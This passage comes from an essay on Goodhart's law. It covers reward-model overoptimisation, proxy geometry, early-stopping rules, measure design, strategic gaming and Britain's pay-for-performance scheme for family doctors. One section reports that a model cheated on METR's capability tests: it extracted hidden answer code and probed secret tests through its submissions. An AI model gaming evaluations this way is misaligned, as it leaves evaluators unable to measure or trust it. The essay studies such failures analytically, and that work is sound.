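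The explanation is geometric. Each way of behaving is a point in a space with many dimensions, given by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible behaviours fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in that space, and optimisation moves roughly in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then slides along it. If the directions of the proxy and the goal are less than 90 degrees apart, the goal rises until optimisation hits the first face. After that, whether the goal keeps rising depends on the angle of the face.

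The two-factor example works the same way with straight edges. The goal is again $x + y$ and the proxy is $x$, and we start at $(1, 3)$, where the goal is 4. Suppose the limit is $2x + y \le 9$. Raising $x$ takes us to $(3, 3)$ and the goal to 6, but each further unit of $x$ lowers $y$ by two units, so the goal falls to 4.5. If the limit is $x + 2y \le 9$ instead, we reach the edge at the same point, but each further unit of $x$ lowers $y$ by only half a unit, so the goal keeps rising until it reaches 9.

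Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a rule for stopping early. We divide the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved by what that gain would be if nothing were in the way, and stop when the ratio falls below $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the largest angle we think there could be between the proxy and the goal. In the example the true angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 0.71. The ratio is 0.45 along the first edge, so we correctly stop at $(3, 3)$, and 0.89 along the second, so we correctly continue.

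Now suppose we know only that the angle is at most 70 degrees. The threshold rises to 0.94, so we stop at $(3, 3)$ in both cases and give up the rise from 6 to 9. In the real experiments, the rule prevented every decline, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. If the true angle is larger than we assumed, the rule may not prevent the decline.

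Developers more often discourage large changes with a penalty that lowers the proxy score as KL divergence grows. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when the proxy's errors have heavy tails, a system can reach an extremely high proxy score despite the penalty and gain almost nothing on the goal.

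### Curves without a peak in the middle

When the reward is a learned model, the curve does not always have to fall eventually. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount and so leaves their order unchanged. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls over-optimisation of a learned reward "fundamental and unavoidable", which is too strong if it means that every curve must eventually fall.

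Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possible shapes: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. They present a theorem that best-of-n and some similar methods can produce only these four, because the curve can turn at most once.

The theorem is stated for any bounded goal, and in that generality it is false. For example, if all possible answers are ranked by proxy score from 0 to 1, and the good ones are those ranked between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, then the chance that best-of-n picks a good answer is $0.9^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.999^n$. This chance rises from 0.40 for a single answer to 0.61 for the best of 3, drops to 0.05 around the best of 45, and climbs to 0.99 by the best of 5,000. For best-of-n, the claim holds when quality changes direction at most once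 as the proxy score rises. Anyone who infers from a single peak that the rest of the curve must go down is relying on that assumption.

In a test on legal reasoning, accuracy declined almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports accuracy on actual legal questions, so its goal doesn't depend on a gold model. At steps 15, 30 and 45 of a 476-step training run, accuracy was 50%, 44% and 33%, while the proxy score rose. The first drop could be chance, since there were only 84 questions, and accuracy may have improved briefly before step 15. The overall decline is much clearer. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

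Other curves level off. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a checker that passes or fails each answer and sometimes passes a wrong one. Suppose the language model is right 30% of the time, and the checker passes 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If we take any answer that passes, we get a right one 27% of the time after one attempt, 59% after three and 86% after ten. The figure never falls with more attempts, but it stays below 89% because some of the answers that pass are wrong.

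Whether such a curve falls can depend on how we define the goal. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer that passes the check. The best number of attempts is then three or fewer, even if the compute for extra attempts is ignored. When the penalty for a wrong answer is ten times the reward for a right one, it is usually best not to use the model at all. This is probably because easy questions get a right answer in the first few attempts. The remaining questions are mostly hard, and an answer to them that passes the check is more likely to be wrong.

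A better selection rule can also remove a decline. On a set of school maths problems, accuracy under ordinary best-of-$n$ rose and then fell as $n$ grew. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a version that marks down unfamiliar answers, and with it accuracy kept rising. This fits the suspicion that unfamiliar answers cause much of the decline, but the test covered a limited range of $n$, so accuracy could still fall at larger values.

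### When the score depends on who counts as a cheat

Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might break down once models could actively manipulate the measure, which theirs could not. By 2026, some models were doing so. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

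METR caught cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to get information about the task's secret tests. The result depends greatly on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
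|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting it as success treats finding the answer key as programming skill. Leaving the attempts out removes the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR instead relied on the general trend and other test results, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

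This supports the mildest claim in the Campbell and Goodhart literature, that a number can stop being informative about the goal. It isn't evidence that the model's real ability fell. METR's post doesn't suggest that OpenAI trained the model to raise this figure, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions may affect how often models cheat.

### From gold models to schools and hospitals

A gold model makes the goal easy to measure, but it leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is how the gold score departs from what people want. The experiments show only how a proxy departs from the gold score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that human judges can also prefer an answer that only appears to do what they asked. In schools, even an honest exam imperfectly predicts what pupils will be able to do as adults, so the Texas researchers followed pupils to the age of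 25.

The experiments show that optimising a fixed proxy can first help and then harm, even when nobody cheats and the measure stays the same. That makes the same pattern more believable in an institution, but we can't use the experiments to predict where the peak would be. A hospital has no equivalent of $d$, and there is no reason to expect a language model's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to apply to it. Its staff also learn from one another and invent new ways to meet a target, so the harm may arrive suddenly. A health service that sets one target is in some ways more like the single riddle than the average over many questions.

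*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Gao and colleagues' successful prediction partly counters this, but they had gold scores for every search of up to 1,000 answers before they predicted the rest. An education ministry would need similar data, which it could get by offering prizes of several sizes to randomly chosen schools and giving every school an exam with nothing at stake. The Kenyan trial came close, but it had only one prize scheme.

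## When does adding a missing factor help, and when can it hurt?

Adding a missing factor helps when we can measure it accurately, give it a sensible weight and stop people from faking it. It can hurt when other factors are still missing, because people may shift effort to the new factor from something unmeasured that matters more.

### Campbell and Ridgway disagree

Campbell assumed that using several imperfect indicators "will alleviate the problem", but gave no argument for this. V. F. Ridgway, who had written about performance measures in 1956, doubted it.

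Martin's *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements* summarises Ridgway's paper on organisations that judge their staff by numbers. Ridgway starts with single measures. A law enforcement agency expected each investigator to handle eight cases a month, so towards the end of the month investigators picked quick, easy cases and left more urgent ones waiting. Factory managers trying to set monthly production records neglected repairs. The obvious remedy is to measure urgency and maintenance as well. By 1954 the management writer Peter Drucker was recommending measures in eight areas, from market standing to public responsibility.

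Ridgway objected that a manager with eight measures still has to judge whether more effort on one of them will improve the organisation's overall performance, or whether losses elsewhere will outweigh the gain. The manager can also relieve the pressure to improve one figure by letting another get worse.

A composite measure, which adds the separate figures together with a weight for each, makes that harder, because letting one figure slip lowers the total. But somebody has to choose the weights, and Ridgway described how a composite measure used by the Air Force caused problems including conflicting roles, lower morale, antagonism between crews and distorted communication. These problems matter, but they don't show that the crews performed worse than they would have under a single measure.

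Campbell and Ridgway could both be right. Ridgway's cases are evidence that using several measures doesn't remove the problem, but Campbell claimed only that it makes the problem milder.

### How much a missing factor is worth

A proxy that includes every factor and weights each one correctly is the same as the goal, so pursuing it can't harm the goal. The practical question is how much we gain by adding only some of the missing factors or correcting only some of the weights.

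In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the option with the best score out of 100 was worth about 1.77 on average. More generally, if the goal has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of $\sigma_\xi^2$, the average is

$$\frac{2.51}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_\xi^2}}.$$

Suppose most of the error comes from one omitted factor, and counting that factor cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.25. The average rises to 2.24. A score with no error would give 2.51, so adding this one factor recovers nearly two-thirds of the loss caused by the error.

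The budget model gives a similar answer. Let the goal be $x + y + z$, where no factor can go below 0 and

$$2^x + 2^y + 2^z \le 30.$$

| Factors in the proxy | Final state $(x, y, z)$ | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | (4.81, 0, 0) | 4.8 |
| $x$ and $y$ | (3.86, 3.86, 0) | 7.7 |
| $x$, $y$ and $z$ | (3.32, 3.32, 3.32) | 10.0 |

Counting a second factor adds 2.9 to the final value of the goal, and counting a third adds another 2.2. We can compare these gains with the cost of measuring each factor, much as Neth compares the loss from using a proxy with the cost of learning the true goal.

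However, adding the second factor doesn't prevent the decline. If we start at $(3, 3, 3)$, where the goal is 9, pursuing $x$ and $y$ still reduces the goal, though by 1.3 instead of 4.2. The goal ends above 9 only if we pursue the complete proxy.

In this model, adding a factor at its true weight cannot make the final state worse. The optimisation has already pushed every uncounted factor to its minimum, so adding one to the measure cannot lower the other uncounted factors any further.

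The weight matters, though. Suppose $y$ is worth only a tenth as much as the others, making the goal $x + y/10 + z$. If we pursue $x$ alone, the goal still ends at 4.81. If we add $y$ at its correct weight, the goal ends slightly higher, at 4.86. If we add $y$ at the same weight as $x$, the goal ends at 4.24, which is worse than leaving $y$ out. Neth mentions this kind of proxy, in which somebody knows which factors matter but not how much, and adds them up. A proxy can therefore include everything that matters and still be poor if the weights are wrong.

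### Revising the proxy along the way

We could keep changing an incomplete proxy instead of trying to write down a complete one at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that one way of doing this leads to the best feasible state if compactness holds. In each round, their proxy contains only two factors, the one where an extra unit of resources would do the most good and the one where it would do the least, while all the others stay fixed.

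We can follow their method in the three-factor example, starting from $(4, 3, 2)$, where the goal is 9. Raising a factor takes more resources the larger it already is, so the same resources raise $z$ the most and $x$ the least. We hold $y$ at 3 and maximise $x + z$, which takes us to $(3.46, 3, 3.46)$ and raises the goal to 9.92. Now $y$ is the smallest factor, so we hold $z$ fixed and maximise $x + y$, which raises the goal to 9.96. Further rounds bring the goal as close as we like to its maximum of 9.97.

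The method depends heavily on holding the remaining factor fixed. If we maximise $x + z$ from the same starting point but let $y$ fall, $y$ drops to 0 and the goal falls to 7.7, whereas maximising the same proxy with $y$ fixed raises the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell take their results to support research on updating an AI system's objective as it works and on limiting the system's side effects on things its objective leaves out.

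Neth points out that the method assumes a lot. Any factor may need to enter the proxy at some stage, so we must be able to measure all of them. To choose the right pair, we need to know how much the goal would gain from each factor, so we must also be able to measure the goal. We also have to hold the other factors constant, which is difficult if we can't measure them. For example, a hospital that can't measure kindness can't easily check that kindness stayed the same while waiting times fell. If we could do all this, including measuring the goal itself, we would hardly need a proxy.

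His own suggestion is to stop when things seem to be getting worse. We then look for a better proxy and start again. This requires less because we only need to know whether the goal is rising or falling, which people can sometimes sense even when they can't measure it. The method may not reach the best state, and if the first proxy is bad enough, things may get worse from the start.

It can be hard even to tell whether pursuing the proxy is helping or harming the goal. The harm may appear only after a delay, or the goal may be falling for an unrelated reason, such as a natural disaster, while pursuing the proxy is helping. An institution may also have legal reasons to keep pursuing a measure after everyone has noticed the damage. With an AI system, stopping also depends on the system letting people switch it off.

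Neth sees a familiar case of revision in arguments about machine intelligence. When a computer passes a test of intelligence, sceptics often say the test wasn't what they meant by intelligence, and others accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth thinks moving them is often reasonable, because the test is a proxy, and we learn what the test left out when a system passes it without being generally intelligent.

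He also discusses the remedy of using several proxies at once and requiring good results on all of them. Machine-learning researchers do this with reward models. It protects against errors that are in only some of the proxies, but not against a factor that is missing from all of them.

### Allowing for factors we can't identify

We may know that we have missed something without knowing what it is. Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI safety, argues in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* that we can allow for this with ordinary expected-value reasoning. In his example, an AI system has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables. People care about 105 of them, but the system can identify only five of these and doesn't know which 100 of the remaining 1,000 matter. Every variable starts at zero and can't go lower, and each extra unit of spending on a variable raises it by less than the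 one before.

If the system maximises only the five known variables, it spends 200 on each, raises each to about 14 and leaves everything else at zero. Armstrong proposes that it instead maximise the expected average of all 105 variables that people care about. Each unknown variable has a one-in-ten chance of being among them, so it is worth spending some of the money on each.

If a variable's value is the square root of the amount spent on it, which fits Armstrong's figure of 14, the system should spend about 67 on each known variable and 0.67 on each unknown one. This raises the expected total for the 105 variables from 71 to 122, even though the system never finds out which of the unknown variables matter.

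Armstrong then makes some of the unknown variables take 40 times as many resources to raise as the others, and the system almost abandons them. He thinks this is a mistake because human values may be fragile, so losing one important thing could ruin everything else. He therefore replaces the average with the lowest value among the 105 variables. Once there are 40 of these harder-to-raise variables, people almost certainly care about at least one of them, and the system raises all 1,005 variables equally.

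With square-root returns, maximising the lowest value leaves every variable at about 0.62, including the five that would otherwise have reached 14. The total for the 105 variables is then 66, lower than the 71 we would get by ignoring the unknown variables. It is therefore a good policy only if values are that fragile. If they simply add up, it wastes most of the budget.

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* raises the more basic objection that a weighted average of many imperfect proxies is itself an imperfect proxy, so it may be no safer to optimise. Unless the true goal has more than half the weight, the system might sacrifice it completely to do well on many wrong ones. Armstrong replied that the system would do this only if value is roughly proportional to resources.

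Suppose we have ten units of a resource to divide between two possible goals, and we think the first is 60% likely to be the true one and the second 40%. If each unit is worth the same as the last, expected value is highest when the first goal gets all ten. If value is instead the square root of the resources a goal gets, the best split is 6.9 units for the first and 3.1 for the second. The system therefore hedges when returns diminish, but not because of uncertainty alone.

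In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong accepts that some behaviour that looks like clear over-optimisation is the best choice given what the system knows. He thinks we fear it because we know something important about our goals that we haven't managed to include, such as diminishing returns or fragility. Including this information makes the system more cautious, but somebody has to know it first.

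The approach also needs a list of everything that might matter. Armstrong's system starts with all 1,005 variables and the assumption that higher values are never worse. He admits that such a list would be hard to produce, and in the later post *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* he concedes that the problem will always remain if key variables are missing from the list. If an AI system's objective includes only world GDP and human survival, no way of combining the two will make the system take happiness into account.

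The later post also explains that putting a variable in the wrong category is much worse than misjudging how many of the listed variables matter. Misjudging the number usually does little damage, because it changes some terms in the calculation by a constant factor. But a system that treats something essential, such as the existence of conscious minds, as one good thing among many may give it up for enough of the others.

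A commenter on that post raises a further difficulty. Suppose we have to drive across a field where an enemy has laid a known number of mines in unknown places. We can't treat every position as equally likely to be mined, because the enemy will have put the mines where they expect us to drive. Similarly, someone who wants to game a measure will look for whichever factor we have weighted too lightly.

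### A second measure that makes things worse

Adding a factor did no harm in the budget model because the uncounted factors were already at their minimum. An invented example shows what can happen when they aren't.

A caseworker has ten hours. Updating records ($x$) is worth 1 an hour, but there are only four hours of it to do. Answering calls ($y$) is also worth 1 an hour, and visiting clients ($z$) is worth 2. Her employer pays a bonus for each hour of work on the tasks it measures. She does the measured tasks first and spends any remaining time on visits, because she believes in them.

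If the employer rewards only records, she spends four hours on them and six on visits, for a total value of $4 + 12 = 16$. The employer then notices that its measure leaves out calls, which also matter, and adds them at their true value. She can now earn a bonus for all ten hours without visiting anyone, and the total value drops to 10. If the employer also rewards visits at their true value, she spends all ten hours on them, and the total value is 20.

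This result depends on what she does with her unrewarded time. The last column below is for a colleague who does nothing useful with hers.

| Tasks rewarded | Spare time goes to visits | Spare time goes to waste |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| Records | 16 | 4 |
| Records and calls | 10 | 10 |
| Records, calls and visits | 20 | 20 |

With the conscientious caseworker, using only some of the measures gives worse results than using none, and using the full set is no better than using none. With her colleague, each added measure improves the results. An employer therefore needs to know which kind of worker it has before it can tell whether measuring calls is a good idea.

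The example also depends on record-keeping being limited to four hours. If records could fill the whole day, rewarding them would already have displaced all the visits, and adding calls would make no difference. Many real targets have a ceiling. For instance, once an emergency department sees every patient within four hours, it earns nothing more by being faster. A new measure is most likely to displace something valuable when the old ones leave people spare time that they use well.

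Measuring visits badly might not help. If the measure is so crude that an hour of visits earns less than an hour of calls, the caseworker still makes no visits, and the total stays at 10. She will start making visits only if the bonus for an hour of them is more than half of what the hour is worth.

Economists call this the problem of the *second best*. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one of the conditions for the best outcome can't hold, meeting more of the others may make things worse. A standard example is a monopoly that pollutes. Suppose a product costs 2 a unit to make and each unit does 3 worth of damage, while buyers will pay $10 - Q$ for the last of $Q$ units. The monopolist keeps the price high by making only 4 units, and the net benefit to society is 12. Competition would raise output to 8 but cut the benefit to 8, because the extra units do more damage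 than they are worth. With both competition and a tax equal to the damage, output is 5 and the benefit is 12.5. Correcting only one fault can reduce the benefit because each fault partly offsets the other.

The same thing can happen when we are only trying to learn about the world. Suppose we want to know whether private tutoring raises exam marks, and it actually has no effect. Tutored children tend to come from richer families, which makes tutoring look 6 marks better than it is. They are also more likely to have been struggling, which makes it look 5 marks worse. If we allow for neither factor, we overestimate the effect by 1 mark. If we allow for income alone, we underestimate it by 5. The political scientist Kevin Clarke made this argument in 2005 against adding control variables to a statistical analysis in the belief that each one brings the answer closer to the truth.

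Partial correction can hurt, but it is a good bet when we know nothing about the remaining errors. If we don't know whether the two errors point the same way, they are as likely to add up to 11 marks as to partly cancel and leave 1. The average squared error is then 61 before we allow for income and 25 afterwards. Correcting one error becomes a bad bet when we have reason to think that the errors offset each other, or that people are already making up for what a measure leaves out, as the caseworker does.

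### Noisy measures, and too many of them

A newly discovered factor is often hard to measure, which may be why the proxy left it out. Suppose the goal is the sum of two independent factors, each normal with a standard deviation of 1, and our score counts only the first. If we pick the highest-scoring of 100 options, its value on the goal is 2.51 on average. Then we start measuring the second factor, but poorly, with an error variance of 7.

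If we add the readings to the score without correcting them, the average drops to 1.67, because we now choose options largely for their measurement errors. If we first multiply the readings by 1/8, the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend, the average rises to 2.66. With the right correction, a measure with only random errors can't lower the expected result, although a very noisy one adds little.

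To make the correction, we have to know how noisy the measure is, and that gets harder as the number of measures grows. Suppose a school knows the later results of 20 former pupils and has 20 separate measures of each pupil. It can usually find weights that reproduce those results exactly, even if the measures are useless for predicting anyone else's. This is overfitting again, caused here by adding more factors.

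The essay *steelmanning inefficiency*, which makes the best case it can for a view its author rejects, complains that supporters of efficiency respond to every failure by measuring even more things. One commenter on the essay blames the trouble in schools on placing total trust in a single test and recommends using several metrics. When the essay's author presses him, the commenter warns that pursuing ever more accurate metrics can also lead to overfitting, and that a school could collect data on its pupils' genes, diets and movements until it was spending everything on data and nothing on teaching. He advises accepting that the measures are uncertain and taking that into account.

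The essay's complaint is fair if people respond to every failure with "we should have measured more", because then no failure could count as evidence against measuring. It is less fair to someone who names a specific missing factor and predicts that including it will improve an audit measure, because that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

### How much weight to give a factor that people can fake

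So far we have assumed that nobody fakes the new measure, even if it is sometimes inaccurate. But an omitted factor often looks like a good predictor partly because people have had no reason to fake it.

Suppose we want to predict people's ability $\theta$, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. We discover a feature $X$ that matches it perfectly, and we start giving people a benefit of $w$ for each unit of $X$. They can now raise $X$ by an amount $g$ without improving their ability, at a cost of $g^2/2\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is how good they are at gaming. Each person keeps going until a little more gaming would cost as much as it gains, which gives $g = w\gamma$. The feature is now

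$$X = \theta + w\gamma.$$

If everybody were equally good at gaming, we could subtract the same amount from each person and recover $\theta$. The trouble comes from the differences between them. Let $\gamma$ have a variance of 1 and no connection with ability. If we use $wX$ as our prediction and correct for the average amount of gaming, the mean squared error is

$$(1-w)^2 + w^4.$$

The first term is what we lose by making too little use of the feature, and the second is the damage from gaming.

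| Weight on the feature | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 1 |
| 1 (its value before anyone gamed it) | 1 |
| 0.68 (re-estimated until it settles) | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (the best fixed weight) | 0.29 |

At full weight, a feature that used to predict ability perfectly is no better than having no information. If we re-estimated the weight from new data each year, it would eventually settle at 0.68, which is the most accurate weight for the amount of gaming it causes. But a lower weight would cause less gaming, and the best choice is to announce 0.59 and keep to it.

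Keeping to it is difficult because, once people have adjusted to 0.59, the data will suggest a weight of 0.74 for the feature, and anyone who adopts that weight will bring the gaming back. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik concluded that, in general, a decision-maker should commit to giving gameable data less weight than its predictive value seems to justify. The economist Ian Ball studied scores that combine several features. In his model, the most accurate score underweights some features to discourage people from distorting them, and overweights others to compensate.

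A factor can also predict ability without improving it. The number of books in a child's home may help predict how well the child reads, but if a school rewards families for owning books, some will buy books they don't read. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt distinguish between changes that cause a better outcome and changes that only improve the score. They show that designing a score to encourage real improvement requires working out what causes what, and past correlations may not be enough to do that.

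A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* gives a related reason to use several measures. If at least one of them tracks a real cause of the goal, then acting on that cause should also raise the others, because they are correlated with the goal. Faking one of the others usually raises only that one. So using a mixture of measures makes real improvement more attractive than faking, unless it is easy to fake them all at once. He admits that this won't work if the set of measures is bad enough.

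Rewarding a measure can help even if the measure doesn't cause what we want. A bonus for higher exam marks can lead a teacher to explain arithmetic better, although the marks themselves don't cause a child to understand it. Rewarding a real cause can still do harm. In the budget examples, more happiness directly improves the goal, but pursuing it does harm once it takes away too much beauty. We therefore have to ask what people will do to raise the new measure, and what they will stop doing to make time for it.

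## What happened when more measures were added?

Adding measures has usually helped a little but has rarely removed the problem. It helps most when the new measures have different errors from the old ones, but in several of the best-studied cases they shared many of the same errors.

The earlier example of picking the highest-scoring of 100 options shows how much this matters. Suppose the score is now the average of $k$ measures. The error in each has a variance of 1, the same as the goal, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The error in the average then has a variance of

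$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}.$$

Extra measures shrink only the second term. This table gives the average value of the option we pick.

| Correlation between errors | 1 measure | 5 measures | 20 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 2.29 | 2.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 1.98 | 2.03 |
| 0.9 | 1.77 | 1.81 | 1.82 |

A perfect measure would give 2.51. Five measures with independent errors recover about 70% of what a single measure loses, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.9, even 20 measures recover hardly any of it. Measures share an error when they all leave out the same factor.

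Combining measures can work very well when nobody is trying to raise them. In one study, economists found that no single short-term measure could substitute for long-term earnings, but a combination could. Once people gain from raising the measures, they look for whatever raises all of them at once, so errors that were independent may become correlated.

### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Extra measures can also change how managers think. They sometimes start treating a measure as if it were the goal, which accounting researchers call *surrogation*. A manager responsible for customer satisfaction may come to believe that the score on a satisfaction survey is satisfaction itself. At Wells Fargo, an American bank, a target for selling each customer more products replaced the aim of building long relationships with customers, and a major scandal over fraudulent accounts followed. Surrogation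 differs from gaming because someone who games a survey knows that the score no longer reflects the goal.

*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments on whether the way a company pays its managers affects surrogation. Managers surrogated less when their pay depended on several measures of a strategic aim than when it depended on one. The paper predicted this from the theory that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a manager asked whether a decision will make customers happier may instead answer whether it will raise the survey score. If there are three scores and they sometimes conflict, there is no single easy question to switch to. Surrogation also persisted when the incentive was removed, and even when chasing the measure cost people money, so self-interest can't fully explain it.

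Later experiments support the link between pay and surrogation but don't repeat the comparison between one measure and several. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, recruited 80 people online to play managers. They read a short business case and made decisions for either fixed or performance-based pay. Those with performance-based pay surrogated significantly more. The study found no detectable difference between imaginary companies with controlling and flexible cultures, though an experiment this small could have missed a modest one.

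Another experiment, *Surrogation*, found that managers surrogate when a measure is present, even if their pay doesn't depend on it. This complicates the case for adding measures, since managers could mistake each new one for the goal. Letting managers help select the strategy may be an easier remedy. In a follow-up, Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that this reduced surrogation, although merely taking part in discussions about the strategy did not have the same effect.

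Using several measures could reduce surrogation even if their errors aren't independent, as long as people notice that the scores differ and remember that none of them is the goal. But if every score leaves out the same factor, managers have to remember that factor themselves.

### Paying family doctors on 146 indicators

In April 2004 the British National Health Service introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, one of the largest experiments in paying doctors by results. It tied up to a quarter of family doctors' income to well over a hundred indicators. Published counts differ, but *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) lists 76 clinical indicators and 70 covering organisation and patients' experience. A practice earned points according to the share of its patients for whom it met each target,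 such as recording a diabetic patient's blood pressure within the past 15 months. In 2007 full marks were worth about £31,000 per doctor.

The designers made the list so long partly to stop doctors from concentrating on too few things. Doran and colleagues tested whether doctors neglected the activities still left off it, using the records of 653,500 patients in 148 English practices. They compared 23 activities that earned points with 19 that didn't. For each activity, they projected the trend from the three years up to spring 2003 and measured how many percentage points the actual figures were above or below it.

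| Activity | First year of the scheme | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring and recording, rewarded | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Measuring and recording, unrewarded | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Prescribing, rewarded | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Prescribing, unrewarded | −0.9 | −1.7 |

So a long list of indicators didn't fully protect the care left off it. But other studies found some positive spillover, with incentives for one group of patients improving the same care for groups outside the scheme.

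On average, the unrewarded care was still improving, but more slowly than the trend predicted. For example, the share of patients with high blood pressure who had a blood glucose test on record rose from 46% to 78% in four years, while the trend predicted 91%. The apparent harm therefore depends on assuming that a figure rising by about ten points a year would have kept rising until nearly every patient had the test. Doran and colleagues checked their method by predicting the last year of the earlier period from the two years before it, and the prediction was only slightly off. But predicting four years ahead is harder, and there were no practices outside the scheme to compare with.

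The gains in rewarded care should also be read with some caution. Five of the six largest were in recording whether patients smoked. Among asthma patients, the share with an up-to-date smoking record rose from 37% to 85% in two years. Doctors may already have been asking some of these patients without recording the answer. After the first year, most practices were above the level that earned full payment on most indicators, so they had no financial reason to improve further on those indicators.

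*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. The typical rewarded indicator was 6.1 points above its earlier trend after one year but only 0.7 points above it after three. Scores for complicated tasks, such as screening diabetic patients' eyes, were 24.3 points above trend after one year and 10.1 after three. Patient outcomes, such as controlled blood pressure, rose to 2.6 points above trend and then fell to 0.7 points below it. Some indicators were already close to 100% and had little room to rise, so these figures probably understate the scheme's effect.

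Hospital and death records are better audit measures, because family doctors don't fill them in. The scheme covered several conditions for which good care can keep people out of hospital. By its third year, admissions for those conditions had fallen by about 8% relative to other admissions, although other policies also aimed to reduce them. Deaths from the conditions covered did not fall faster than they did in comparable countries. Patients reported slightly less continuity of care, a risk already raised in several studies of practice staff.

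The weights may also have been a problem. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* compared the payments for 28 of the clinical indicators with published estimates of lives saved and healthy years gained, and found no relationship. Giving a minor factor too much weight can do more harm than leaving it out, as the budget example in the last section showed, so a list of 146 indicators isn't necessarily closer to the goal than a short one.

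Nobody ran a version of the scheme with only ten indicators, so we can't tell from these studies whether the long list caused less neglect than a short one would have. The studies show only that some neglect probably remained.

### What happened when the payments stopped

Scotland abolished the scheme in April 2016 to reduce paperwork and give doctors more time for patients, while England kept it. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 indicators that both countries kept recording. Three years later, ten were significantly lower in Scotland than expected from the comparison with England. Care plans for people with serious mental illness were 40 percentage points lower, foot checks for diabetic patients were 23 points lower, and the blood-pressure indicators were 13 to 19 points lower. Flu vaccination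 showed no significant difference.

This could reflect fewer recorded readings, rather than worse blood pressure among Scottish patients, after the money stopped. Under the scheme's rules, a patient with no recorded reading counts as a patient whose blood pressure isn't under control. If a practice records readings for 90% of its patients and 80% of those readings are on target, the indicator is 72%. If it then records readings for only 75% of its patients, with the same share on target, the indicator drops to 60%, even if nobody's blood pressure has changed.

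Extra measures are less useful when they share a source of error. The scheme rewarded doctors for measuring blood pressure and for controlling it, but the second indicator is a weaker check on the first than it seems, because both fall when doctors stop writing things down and rise when they start again.

Comparing blood pressure with blood sugar gives a hint of how much of the fall was due to recording. Practices usually take blood pressure themselves, whereas a laboratory measures long-term blood sugar. In the first year after abolition, the two blood-pressure indicators for diabetic patients in Scotland fell by 5.3 and 6.8 points, while the three blood-sugar indicators changed by −1.9, −0.6 and +0.3. If the care of diabetic patients had generally got worse, we might expect their blood-sugar control to worsen too. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two conditions need different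 treatment, and Doran and colleagues found no consistent link between the changes they saw and who did the measuring.

Doctors could also influence the readings. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the blood-pressure readings used for payment were systematically lower than those taken at other times of the year, and were at the payment target. A third indicator based on the same readings would have had the same fault.

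Performance doesn't always fall when an indicator is dropped. Morales and colleagues describe a study of eight indicators that earned payments only from 2004 to 2006. Performance on them held up until 2012, but for seven of the eight, another indicator still rewarded the same work indirectly. For example, a practice that earned money for controlling blood pressure still had to measure it. The extra indicators were largely redundant, and practices had documented them for little benefit. But when England dropped 12 indicators in 2014, recorded performance fell on all of them within a year.

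The effect can be reversed just as quickly. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* studied people with serious mental illness. Recorded checks of their weight, cholesterol and drinking changed immediately when the scheme stopped rewarding them and again when it restored the rewards, so years of payment had evidently not made the checks a lasting habit.

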